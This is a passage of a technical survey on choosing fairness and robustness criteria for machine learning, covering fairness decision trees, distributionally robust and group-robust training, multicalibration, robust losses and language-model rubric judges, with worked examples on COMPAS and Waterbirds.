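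For COMPAS, the user's answers can change which criterion the guide recommends. A user who attributes the difference in rearrest rates to past discrimination should assume equal base rates, which leads to demographic parity and its variants. A user who accepts the difference as real must then say whether the outcome data are reliable. Ruf and Detyniecki give reoffending as an example where the truth is not immediately available, and in such cases they again recommend demographic parity or a variant. A user who trusts the arrest records anyway reaches a question about precision and recall. Because detention is punitive, the guide's rule of thumb favours precision (positive predictive value), which points towards predictive parity.

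So two people who agree about every feature of the software can use the tree and reach different criteria because they disagree about policing. Still, they have to state that disagreement openly to use the tree. In its online version, developers can record the reason for each answer, so the people affected can see which answer to challenge.

Later tools work similarly. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) offers a flowchart based on twelve considerations, including whether the system classifies cases or generates content. *How to Choose a Fairness Measure*, by Picogna, de Swart and colleagues, presents a workflow for auditors that is built into the free statistics program JASP, and demonstrates it on COMPAS and on a case involving DUO, the Dutch student finance agency. According to the manual *Fairness Workflow*, the user answers at most four questions, and the program then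 tests whether the chosen measure differs between groups.

Trees like these depend on which questions their designers include and in what order. Büyük (2023) automated part of this design work in a master's thesis at Utrecht University, *Automatic Fairness Criteria and Fair Model Selection for Critical ML Tasks*. Büyük listed the characteristics of fairness measures, built a tree of questions from them, mutated it to generate candidate trees and selected the best one. The resulting toolkit, also in JASP, guides users to both a criterion and a model.

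Someone must choose a standard for judging trees before mutation can improve the questions, and different standards can favour different trees. The shortest tree saves users time but may merge cases that deserve different criteria. The tree that most often matches experts' judgments will reproduce their oversights.

All these trees are automatic in the weaker sense. Unlike metric elicitation in its simplest form, they choose the formula, but they usually don't specify how large a gap to tolerate or how much accuracy to give up to reduce it.

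### Reducing many metrics to a few

*Finding Representative Group Fairness Metrics Using Correlation Estimations* (Anahideh et al., 2021), also known as *On the Choice of Fairness*, presents a method that needs almost no answers from the user. It is based on the observation that many fairness metrics overlap. If the gaps measured by two metrics nearly always rise and fall together for a given dataset and type of model, reducing one will probably reduce the other.

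The tool estimates the correlations between metrics by repeated random sampling and selects a small set of metrics to represent the rest. Standard software can then reduce unfairness as measured by that set. Anahideh and colleagues report, based on theory and experiments, that improving a representative metric approximately improves the metrics it represents. The correlations depend on the training data and the type of model, so the tool estimates them again for each problem.

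This comes closest to being "automatic" in the strictest sense, with no human input. But people still supply the initial list of metrics, and only metrics on that list can become representatives.

Correlation between metrics measures their redundancy but not their importance. Suppose a list has nine metrics that track differences in selection rates and one that tracks false positive rates. A tool that groups them by correlation might return one metric of each kind, and the developer would still have to decide how much weight to give each. If the two are negatively correlated, improving one will tend to worsen the other, so the developer still faces the original conflict. Correlations may also weaken once a developer optimises one of the metrics, because training can lower it in ways that were rare among the sampled models.

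### When people cannot compare two options

Ali and colleagues gave participants two buttons, one under each test, so everyone had to choose one of the tests. But a judge comparing tool A, which has few errors and a large gap, with tool C, which has more errors and a small gap, might be unable to rank them. This differs from finding them equally good. If the judge found them equally good, lowering A's error slightly would make A better, whereas a judge who couldn't rank them probably still couldn't after that change.

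In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) treat "incomparable" as a meaningful answer. They study reinforcement learning, where a program learns how to act from rewards, and they infer those rewards from people's comparisons of recorded behaviour. A person may be unable to choose between two recordings of driving, for example, because one shows faster driving and the other safer driving. Developers commonly discard these answers, but Drago and colleagues argue that they show where objectives conflict.

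Their model allows four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable. Each option has a separate value for each objective. With two objectives, let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the first option's advantages over the second. The probability of each answer is proportional to the exponential of its score:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | $(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
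| Second is better | $-(\delta_1+\delta_2)/2$ |
| Equally good | $\alpha$ |
| Incomparable | $\gamma\,\lvert\delta_1-\delta_2\rvert/\sqrt{2}+\beta$ |

$\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how readily the person gives the last two answers, and $\gamma$ describes how sensitive the person is to conflict. For example, if $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ and $\gamma = 1$, and the first option is better by 4 on both objectives, the person prefers it with a probability of 94 per cent. With the same values, if the first option is better by 4 on one objective and worse by 4 on the other, the person answers "incomparable" with a probability of 98 per cent. If the options are identical, "equally good" is the most likely answer, at 48 per cent.

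Allowing the fourth answer makes learning harder. Drago and colleagues prove that with two or more objectives, no model that behaves sensibly in such clear cases can give a convex loss for every answer. Training may therefore settle on a solution that is not the best, even though no small change would improve it. The resulting error can be larger when people answer "incomparable" more often.

In this model, even unlimited data would determine the sum of the objectives but would not fully determine the individual objectives. With two objectives, the answers determine each one, except for which is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can explain the same answers equally well. For example, a county whose judges cared about error, the gap in false positive rates and the cost of detention might recover the total but not the three separate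 concerns.

The method is automatic in the weaker sense, but it returns a set of good policies, so someone still has to choose one. With two objectives, any policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the learned rewards also maximizes some weighted sum of the true rewards. This guarantee does not extend to compromises like tool B.

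## Criteria that need no named group or fixed strength

Developers often cannot name the groups that a fairness criterion should compare. For example, Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues point out in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning* (2020) that US lenders must treat applicants fairly but mostly may not ask about race. The right loss may also change after training, and developers may not know how strong a robustness requirement should be. Some methods leave the group, the loss or the strength unspecified and use the data to determine it, but each method needs an assumption to replace what it leaves out.

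### Training for the worst reweighting of the data

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so a small group has little influence on the model. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto et al., 2018) shows how that influence can shrink further over time. Users who get poor results leave, the next model learns from fewer of them, and their results get worse. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similar accuracy, but after 500 rounds one had almost disappeared.

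Their remedy is distributionally robust training, which minimises the highest average loss over all reweightings of the data within a distance $r$ of the original:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\, D(Q\|P)\le r}\ \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta; Z)], \qquad D(Q\|P) = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(w-1)^2\big].$$

Here $P$ is the original distribution, $Q$ is a reweighted one, and $w$ is the weight that $Q$ gives a case relative to $P$. For groups that each make up at least a share $\alpha_{\min}$ of the data, Hashimoto and colleagues set $r = (1/\alpha_{\min} - 1)^2$, which allows $Q$ to put all its weight on any one group. The robust loss is therefore an upper bound on the worst group's average loss, and training can lower this bound without knowing who belongs to the group.

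For example, ten cases might have losses of 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 4 and 6. If the smallest group is half of the data, $r$ is 1 and the robust loss is 3.36. The limit holds because the highest average loss for any group of five is 2.8. If the smallest group is a fifth of the data, $r$ is 16. All the weight can then go to the worst case, which gives a robust loss of 6, although the worst two cases average only 5. The formula therefore also protects groups smaller than the developer intended.

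Hashimoto and colleagues tested the method on autocomplete systems trained on 366,361 tweets, some in African-American English and some in standard American English. They paid online workers to retype tweets with these systems, collected ratings from 1,000 workers, and simulated how the user base would change. For tweets in African-American English, median satisfaction rose from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5, and the share of users who would stay rose from 70 to 85 per cent. Both figures fell slightly for standard English. The workers copied assigned tweets, so the test did not establish whether speakers of African-American English would stay.

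The researchers consider their method unsuitable for decisions about loans, crime or admissions. It protects the cases with the highest losses, and those cases may not belong to the groups that have suffered discrimination.

### An adversary that looks for patterns

High losses also come from mistakes in the data. If a clerk records the wrong outcome for a defendant, a good model will have a high loss on that case, and distributionally robust training will give it more weight. Lahoti and colleagues try to avoid this with adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), which trains two models against each other. The learner $h_\theta$ makes the predictions, and the adversary $f_\phi$ sets the weights of the training cases:

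$$\min_\theta\ \max_\phi\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i)\,\ell(h_\theta(x_i),y_i), \qquad \lambda_\phi(x_i,y_i) = 1 + n\,\frac{f_\phi(x_i,y_i)}{\sum_j f_\phi(x_j,y_j)}.$$

Dividing by the sum prevents the adversary from increasing the total loss without limit by scaling up every weight. Adding 1 ensures that every case contributes to training. The method resembles the agnostic learning of Cortes and colleagues, but it applies the least favourable weights to cases instead of losses.

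The adversary computes each case's weight from the case's features and recorded outcome, and in the experiments it could combine these only linearly. It can therefore raise the weights of young defendants who were rearrested, for example, but it cannot easily single out one case that a clerk recorded incorrectly.

On the Adult census data, ARL raised the area under the ROC curve (AUC) for the smallest group from 0.875 to 0.942, and the overall AUC from 0.898 to 0.907. Distributionally robust training reached 0.933 for the smallest group when tuned for overall AUC, so most of the gain did not depend on the adversary. On the COMPAS data, the lowest AUC of any group fell from 0.674 to 0.658 with ARL, and to 0.616 with distributionally robust training tuned in the same way.

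Lahoti and colleagues suggest that the result on COMPAS was poor because the rearrest labels are noisy and the other data are less predictive of race. A linear model could predict race from the features and outcomes with 90 per cent accuracy on Adult but only 61 per cent on COMPAS. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 85 per cent of the people in Adult are white, so a model that always guessed "white" would do nearly as well on Adult.

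ARL doesn't need named groups, but it still uses a particular definition of fairness. It is designed to improve results for the worst-off group, even if gaps between groups remain. On the Adult dataset, its lowest group AUC was 0.881, compared with 0.835 for a rival method that reduces gaps. A developer who wanted equal error rates might still prefer the rival. Lahoti and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check whether ARL has helped without a record of group membership.

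### Learning from a first model's mistakes

The mistakes of an ordinary model offer another clue to which cases it neglects. *Just Train Twice* (JTT) trains an ordinary model for a limited time and collects the training cases it gets wrong in an error set $E$. It then trains a second model, counting those cases $\lambda$ times:

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

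In the Waterbirds photographs, waterbirds on land make up 1.2 per cent of the training images but 19.1 per cent of the error set. The error set contains 87.5 per cent of the waterbirds on land, so the second model learns much more from them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 72.6 to 86.7 per cent. Group DRO, which uses the true group labels, reached 91.4 per cent. Across four datasets, JTT closed 75 per cent of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO.

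A developer still has to choose how long to train the first model and how large to make $\lambda$. The researchers chose the values that gave the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. When they chose by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 62.5 per cent, lower than with ordinary training. A small validation set of 119 labelled images gave as good a result as the full set, but developers can't assign the group labels without knowing that the background matters.

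Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, use a first model differently. Their method, EIIL, splits the training data into two artificial environments. For a fixed reference model with internal representation $\Phi$, it looks for the split that most strongly violates

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\ e=1] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid \Phi(X)=h,\ e=2].$$

Suppose the reference model recognises waterbirds by the water. The split that violates the equation most puts birds with their usual background in one environment and birds with the wrong background in the other. A prediction of "waterbird" from the reference model then goes with waterbirds in the first environment and landbirds in the second. A new model trained to do well in both environments cannot rely on the background. On Waterbirds, this method raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3 to 78.7 per cent,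 while training with true group labels reached 84.6 per cent. These figures do not show that JTT is better, because ordinary training also scored 12 points lower in this study than in the JTT study.

EIIL can fail if the reference model already relies on the right feature instead of the shortcut. Creager and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits whose colour matched the label in most training images but in few test images. When a quarter of the labels were wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape did, so the reference model relied on colour and EIIL worked. When fewer than 10 per cent were wrong, the reference model relied on shape. EIIL then treated shape as the shortcut and failed, while ordinary training did well.

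Both JTT and EIIL also struggle with several shortcuts, as Li and colleagues found on UrbanCars.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that no method can work on every version of the coloured digits without further information. Their proof uses two ways of generating the data. Half of the images come from each of two places, but nobody has recorded which images came from which place.

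| | First process | Second process |
|---|---|---|
| Shape matches the label | 75% in both places | 80% in one place, 70% in the other |
| Colour matches the label | 80% in one place, 90% in the other | 85% in both places |

Shape is the stable cue in the first process and colour in the second. When the places are pooled, shape matches the label in 75 per cent of images and colour in 85 per cent, whichever process produced them. Both cues match in 63.75 per cent, only shape in 11.25 per cent, only colour in 21.25 per cent, and neither in 3.75 per cent. The two datasets are statistically identical, so a learner that works for one process must fail for the other, however many images it is trained on.

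Lin and colleagues extend this to a general theorem. For any pooled data that contain a shortcut, another process with different stable features could have produced the same data. Li and colleagues cite the theorem to explain why their method relies on the developer to specify the types of shortcut.

To confirm the problem in practice, Lin and colleagues built the second version of the digits, in which the model should trust the colour. EIIL scored 67.2 per cent on the usual version and 17.8 per cent on the new one. A method that knew which place each image came from scored 66.4 and 84.7 per cent. EIIL's success on the usual version therefore depended on an assumption that happened to be true of it. The other methods make assumptions too:

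| Method | Assumption | What the developer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Distributionally robust training | The neglected group has high losses and is not too small | The smallest share, $\alpha_{\min}$ |
| ARL | Features and outcomes reveal which cases the model neglects | The form of the adversary |
| JTT | The first model's errors fall largely on the neglected group | A validation set with group labels |
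| EIIL | The reference model relies on the shortcut | The reference model |

Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, infers the environments from an extra variable, such as the date or location of each case. This takes less work than labelling groups, but somebody must pick a variable along which the shortcut varies and the true relationship does not. Location might be a poor choice for COMPAS, because policing and reoffending may both vary between neighbourhoods.

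Newer methods still need an assumption, but a different one. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses the model's uncertainty to find neglected cases, which works only if the model is uncertain about those cases. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that corrections were usually weaker with automatically inferred group labels than with true ones. Large differences in group size also made the inferred labels more likely to capture a feature that had arisen by chance.

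Relying on high losses is particularly risky when someone may have tampered with the data. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, a method that selects cases by their loss cannot separate a genuine minority from poison (training examples that an attacker has planted). A developer may therefore strengthen the attack by giving high-loss cases more weight, or remove the minority by discarding them.

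### Calibration for many groups at once

A developer who cannot name one group may still be able to describe a large collection of possible groups. Multicalibration, which Úrsula Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires a score $S$ to be nearly calibrated on every group $g$ in such a collection $\mathcal{C}$:

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[\,Y - S \mid S=s,\ X \in g\,]\,\big| \le \tau \quad \text{for every } g \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and every score } s.$$

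In practice, the requirement does not apply to combinations of group and score with too few people to measure. The groups may overlap, and $\mathcal{C}$ can be very large. It might include every group, such as unemployed men under 25, that a developer can define with three yes-or-no questions about the recorded features.

The standard algorithm searches for a group and score where the average outcome differs from the score by more than $\tau$. It shifts those people's scores by the difference and searches again. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by the share of people affected times the square of the shift. If every correction affects at least 1 per cent of people and shifts their scores by at least 0.05, the error falls by at least 0.000025 each time. If everybody starts with a score of 0.5, the squared error is 0.25, so the algorithm needs at most 10,000 corrections. The search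 is the hard part, because checking every group in a very large collection may take too long.

Multicalibration does not protect a group that the recorded features cannot define. Lahoti and colleagues make this point about several related methods, which assume the model's inputs include the protected features. If $\mathcal{C}$ includes racial groups whose base rates differ, multicalibration also conflicts with balanced scores, just as ordinary calibration by group does.

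### One predictor for many losses

In 2021 Parikshit Gopalan and colleagues showed that a multicalibrated score also lets developers postpone the choice of loss. They defined an omnipredictor as a score $p$ that can compete under every loss $\ell$ in some large class. For each loss there must be a simple rule $k_\ell$ for turning scores into decisions such that

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(k_\ell(p(X)), Y)] \le \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \mathbb{E}[\ell(c(X), Y)] + \varepsilon.$$

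In this formula $\mathcal{C}$ is a collection of competing prediction rules, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. The rule $k_\ell$ treats the score as a true probability and picks the decision $a$ with the lowest expected loss:

$$k_\ell(p) = \arg\min_a\ \big[\,p\,\ell(a,1) + (1-p)\,\ell(a,0)\,\big].$$

Gopalan and colleagues proved that a score multicalibrated over $\mathcal{C}$ is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that do not change too steeply. If the county with a threshold of 0.8 later decided that a false alarm was only half as bad as a miss, it could use the rule to lower the threshold to one third without retraining the model.

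Ordinary calibration does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose half of the defendants belong to a group with a rearrest rate of 20 per cent and the other half to a group with a rate of 80 per cent. A score of 0.5 for everybody is calibrated overall, but it leads to the same decision for everybody under any loss. A simple rule that uses the groups would often do better. Multicalibration over these groups rules out the constant score because that score is off by 0.3 in each group.

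The guarantee compares the omnipredictor only with the rules in $\mathcal{C}$, so if all of those are poor, the omnipredictor may be poor too. It also covers only losses that depend on one person's decision and outcome, which excludes fairness gaps because they compare groups of people.

Lunjia Hu and colleagues later extended omniprediction to problems with constraints, including several fairness criteria. Their version relies on stronger forms of multicalibration and lets a developer choose both the loss and the constraint after training, but the developer must know in advance which groups the constraint will compare. For example, a county could choose between demographic parity and equal true positive rates after training, as long as it had decided beforehand whether to compare racial groups.

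Omniprediction therefore makes it cheap to change a criterion, without providing a reason to prefer one.

### Letting the data set the shape of a loss

Some robustness criteria limit the influence of large errors instead of increasing it. If a distance sensor occasionally fails, its worst readings should hardly affect the model. In 2019 Jonathan Barron, a researcher at Google, published a loss whose tolerance for such readings depends on a shape parameter $a$:

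$$\rho(x, a, c) = \frac{|a-2|}{a}\left[\left(\frac{(x/c)^2}{|a-2|} + 1\right)^{a/2} - 1\right].$$

The residual $x$ is the difference between the prediction and the truth, and $c$ sets the scale on which an error counts as large. As $a$ approaches 2, the formula becomes half the squared error. At $a = 1$ it is a smooth version of the absolute error, and as $a$ approaches 0 it becomes a logarithm, which grows very slowly. With $c = 1$, an error of 10 gives a loss of 50 as $a$ approaches 2, 9.05 at $a = 1$, and 3.93 as $a$ approaches 0.

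A program cannot choose $a$ simply by minimising this loss, because lowering $a$ never increases the loss on any error. It would always pick the lowest value allowed, even for data without a single outlier. Barron's solution is to turn the loss into a probability distribution over errors and minimise the negative log-likelihood:

$$\rho(x,a,c) + \log c + \log Z(a), \qquad Z(a) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-\rho(x,a,1)}\,dx.$$

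The normalising term $\log Z(a)$ makes a low $a$ costly. A distribution that allows for large errors must assign less probability to small ones, so a low $a$ is worthwhile only if the data contain enough large errors. The table gives the total for three sets of ten residuals, with $c$ fixed at 1:

| Residuals | $a=2$ | $a=1$ | $a=0$ | Lowest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of size 1 | 14.2 | 16.0 | 19.0 | $a=2$ |
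| Nine of size 1, one of size 4 | 21.7 | 18.7 | 20.8 | $a=1$ |
| Nine of size 1, one of size 10 | 63.7 | 24.6 | 22.5 | $a=0$ |

Without the normalising term, $a=0$ would have the lowest total in every row. With the term included, training can adjust $a$ along with the model and use different values of $a$ for different outputs. The integral is infinite for negative $a$, so this method cannot select the most outlier-resistant shapes in the family.

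Barron's loss reduces the influence of a large error, while distributionally robust training increases it. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and leave open whether a method can both protect unknown groups and resist outliers. A large error may come from a broken sensor or from a person whom the model serves badly, and one cannot tell which from its size. A program can tune either criterion automatically, but someone has to know what kind of errors the data contain before choosing between them.

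### Setting a radius from the sample

Distributionally robust training also has a strength to set, the radius $r$, which Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy proposed calculating from the sample. They measure the distance between two distributions by the smallest average movement of cases that makes one match the other, often squaring the distance each case moves. They choose the smallest radius for which, with a probability of say 95 per cent, some distribution within that radius of the sample would make the true best parameters optimal.

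Suppose, for example, that the task is to estimate a mean under squared-error loss. The true mean $\theta$ is optimal only for distributions whose mean is $\theta$. Shifting every observation by $\theta - \bar x$, where $\bar x$ is the sample mean, gives the sample that mean with the smallest possible mean squared movement, $(\bar x - \theta)^2$. For $n$ observations with standard deviation $\sigma$, this quantity is below about $3.84\,\sigma^2/n$ in 95 per cent of large samples, so the radius is set to that value. If $\sigma$ is 10, the radius is 0.96 for 400 observations and 0.0096 for 40,000.

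In some common regression methods, the same reasoning gives the penalty size, which developers otherwise find by training with many values and comparing the results.

A radius set in this way covers only the error from having a limited sample, so it shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. Hashimoto and colleagues' radius stays the same however much data there is, because a small group remains a small share of a large sample. Both suit their purposes, but a county that wants protection against changes in next year's defendants cannot calculate the necessary radius from this year's records. The county must also choose the probability and a measure of how far one case is from another. For defendants, that measure is as hard to define as the distance between people in individual fairness.

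### When a new criterion selects the same model

Adjusting a criterion's strength is useful only if it can change which model is best. In *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control*, Holland (2024) studies cases where it cannot. Criterion collapse occurs when any model that is optimal by one criterion is also optimal by another.

It happens readily with the zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. The error rate $e$ then determines the whole distribution of losses. The CVaR, the average loss of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, is

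$$\min\left(\frac{e}{\alpha},\ 1\right).$$

With $\alpha = 0.2$, tools with error rates of 10 and 16 per cent have CVaRs of 0.5 and 0.8. With $\alpha = 0.1$, both have a CVaR of 1. The second tool does not have the lower CVaR at any value of $\alpha$, so a program could try a hundred values and find that the most accurate model was optimal under all of them.

Earlier work had shown this for CVaR and distributionally robust criteria. Holland proves it for a much wider range, including quantiles and tilted risk, which gives exponentially more weight to higher losses. The main requirement is that the criterion never improves when losses rise.

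The result means that a criterion that leaves out groups can miss differences in error between them. Suppose one tool is wrong about 10 per cent of people in each of two equal groups, and another is wrong about 2 per cent of one group and 18 per cent of the other. Both have an overall error rate of 10 per cent, so they have the same CVaR for every $\alpha$. Their worst-group errors differ, at 10 and 18 per cent, but calculating these requires knowing the groups.

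Developers seldom train on the zero-one loss, because it gives the training procedure no useful gradient. With the smoother losses they use instead, the criteria can select different models, especially when the set of available models is limited. But Holland shows that with very flexible models and common two-class losses, minimising the tilted risk or some similar criteria still leads to a model with the lowest error rate. Criteria that can also penalise losses for being too low avoid this outcome. The proofs for smoother losses cover only two-class problems, so they don't apply to most image recognition.

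### Choosing a model for a shift nobody has seen

Developers usually compare models on held-out data, but this helps only if those data resemble the cases the model will be used on. In 2020, Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz compared methods for making image classifiers work in new settings, tuning all of them with equal care. None consistently beat ordinary training, which Creager and colleagues cite as evidence of how much model selection matters. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing among the models it produces.

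Each obvious selection rule has a weakness. A model can score well on held-out images from the training settings by using shortcuts that work there. A developer can instead hold out one whole setting, such as a hospital, but the next hospital may differ in another way. Images from the new setting would be the best guide, but a developer who already has them is no longer preparing for an unseen shift.

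According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, leading methods can fail when a benchmark's images are merely divided differently between training and test sets. A method's ranking on a benchmark may therefore depend partly on how the data happened to be split.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, suggest that one reason for the mixed record of methods that look for stable features is that the training environments may be too similar. If a shortcut behaves identically in all of them, it may be impossible to distinguish from a stable feature, even with unlimited data. In one model they analyse, halving the difference between environments quadruples the amount of data needed, so a few very different environments can be more useful than many similar ones.

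The other explanation is computational. Zhou and colleagues construct problems with as few as two environments in which an exhaustive search would find the stable feature from a moderate amount of data. But that search takes exponential time, and no fast algorithm can succeed unless an unproven assumption about the hardness of a related problem is false. The result concerns the worst case, so ordinary datasets may be much easier. Still, a failed search does not prove that the data lack the information needed to find the stable feature.

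Zhou and colleagues recommend measuring the diversity of the environments before blaming the algorithm. For each feature, a developer calculates its correlation with the label in every environment and subtracts the lowest value from the highest. The median of these differences is a rough measure of diversity, though some shortcuts may hardly vary even when the median is high. A county could run this check on several years of arrest records, but a policing bias that stayed the same throughout would look like a stable fact about defendants.

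## Language models that write their own grading criteria

A county can compare a risk tool's prediction with what later happened, but when a language model answers a patient's question in several paragraphs, there is no record of the correct answer to compare them with. Developers therefore often write the criterion in words, as a general principle or a rubric (a weighted list of requirements for one question), and have a second language model judge whether the text satisfies it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes how rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks where no program can check the answer.

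A rubric still produces a number. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$ and the judge's verdict $c_j$ is 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", the score is

$$\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

Suppose a rubric gives a weight of 1.0 to an essential point, 0.7 to an important one, 0.3 to an optional one, and 0.9 to avoiding a particular error. An accurate answer that makes only the essential point scores 1.9/2.9, or 0.66. An answer that makes all three points but commits the error scores higher, at 2.0/2.9, or 0.69. The criterion function includes the judge as well as the rubric's wording and weights, because another judge may return different verdicts on the same answer.

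### Principles that people write

Developers usually trained an assistant by having people compare pairs of answers, training a preference model to predict their choices, and using its scores as the reward. This took tens of thousands of human labels. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from Anthropic, replaced the human labels about harm with 16 written principles. In the first stage, a model answers prompts designed to provoke harmful replies, criticises each answer against a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. The researchers then train a new model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the new model produces pairs of answers, and a feedback model picks the better one in each pair according to a randomly drawn principle. The researchers use these choices, together with human labels for helpfulness, to train the preference model that supplies the reward.

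Crowdworkers found the resulting assistants less harmful than assistants trained on human labels about harm. The new assistants also almost never gave evasive answers, but too much training made them add stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for".

Bai and colleagues say they chose these criteria themselves in a fairly ad hoc way. The principles also leave much of the judgment to the feedback model. Under one of them, the model picks the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. Harmlessness scores hardly changed when the researchers varied the number of principles used for rewriting. This suggests that the scores depended largely on what the model had already learned about harm, though the evidence is weak because many of the principles were similar.

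### Principles inferred from preferences

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run the process backwards. The input is a set of answer pairs with a label for the preferred answer in each. The output is a list $c$ of at most $n$ principles, chosen so that a language model $M$ that follows them reproduces as many of the original preferences $p_o$ as possible:

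$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{with} \quad |c| \le n.$$

A language model first proposes principles that could explain each choice. A program groups similar proposals and keeps one from each group. The model then applies each remaining principle to every pair. The program drops principles that apply to fewer than a tenth of the pairs and keeps those whose correct verdicts most outnumber their incorrect ones. The method trains no model and, unlike metric elicitation, finds the criterion's terms itself.

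To test whether inferred principles could override a model's default judgements, the researchers reversed every label in a set of human preferences. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27 per cent of the reversed labels. With principles inferred from 65 other pairs, it agreed with 66 per cent, though simply reversing its original verdicts would have produced 73 per cent agreement. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the criterion depended on the model applying them as well as on their wording.

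The method is probably more useful for inspecting preferences than for setting a training target. In one large collection of user votes, a principle of choosing the answer that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity" predicted 57.1 per cent of the choices to which it applied. Someone would have to notice that principle and delete it before training. People from different regions also produced different lists, one favouring concise answers and another often favouring detail. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several lists may fit the same data equally well, and that a principle can predict people's choices without being the reason for them.

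### Principles that the judge writes for each question

The Chinese company DeepSeek went further by having the judge write new principles for every question. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) call this method self-principled critique tuning in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*. The judge receives a question and one or more answers, writes principles suited to them, criticises each answer by those principles, and scores it from 1 to 10.

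Asking a model to write its own principles does not help much by itself. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o picked the better answer 76.1 per cent of the time without principles and 75.9 per cent with principles it wrote itself. Keeping only the principles that had led to correct verdicts raised this to 77.8 per cent, but this filtering requires knowing the correct verdicts.

Liu and colleagues therefore trained the judge, first on examples where its verdict was right and then by reinforcement learning. When there are several answers, the reward is

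$$\hat r = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if the answer labelled best gets the highest score} \\ -1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The labels come from existing preference data. The reward depends only on the scores, so training can reinforce a bad principle that happens to accompany correct verdicts. The trained judge averaged 69.9 across four benchmark scores, compared with 67.5 for a version that wrote no principles. Sampling 32 sets of principles and adding up the scores raised the average to 71.0. Using another model to discard the less reliable half of the samples raised it to 72.8, slightly above GPT-4o's 71.3.

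### Rubrics as the training reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses model-written criteria to train the model that answers the questions. Given a question and a reference answer, a strong language model writes 7 to 20 criteria and labels each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The model under training then produces 16 answers to the question. GPT-4o-mini scores them against these criteria, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely.

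The researchers compared several rewards on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics by physicians:

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge's overall rating | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0 |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, with reference answer | 35.9 |

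Model-written rubrics therefore did at least as well as human-written ones, which is the best evidence that a model can take over writing them. But the reference answer accounted for 3.9 points, so much of the expertise came from whoever wrote that answer. In the versions shown here, the judge read the whole rubric and returned a single rating, so it also determined how much each criterion counted. GPT-4o-mini also graded the test answers in the study's main evaluation, so the trained models may partly have learned to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini rates highly.

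### The Fairness Reward Model

*Guiding LLM Decision-Making with Fairness Reward Models* (Hall, Subbiah and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to decisions about people. The researchers started with 4,395 questions from BBQ, a test of whether models answer from stereotypes when the stated facts are insufficient. Four Llama models produced 255,000 steps of reasoning about the questions, and GPT-4o-mini labelled 53,500 of them biased and the rest unbiased. The researchers then trained a small model to predict the labels.

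To decide a new case, a language model writes 32 chains of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The small model scores every step for fairness, and $r_k$ is the average score of chain $k$. The answers are then put to a vote in which chain $k$ has the weight

$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}.$$

In one COMPAS case, a chain that treated race as neutral and ended in "low risk" scored 0.931. Another chain, which cited the defendant's race as a reason for concern and ended in "high risk", scored 0.699. The researchers set $\tau$, which controls the strength of the correction. With $\tau = 0.2$, the value used in most of the experiments, the first chain has 3.2 times the weight of the second, but with $\tau = 0.8$ it has only 1.3 times the weight.

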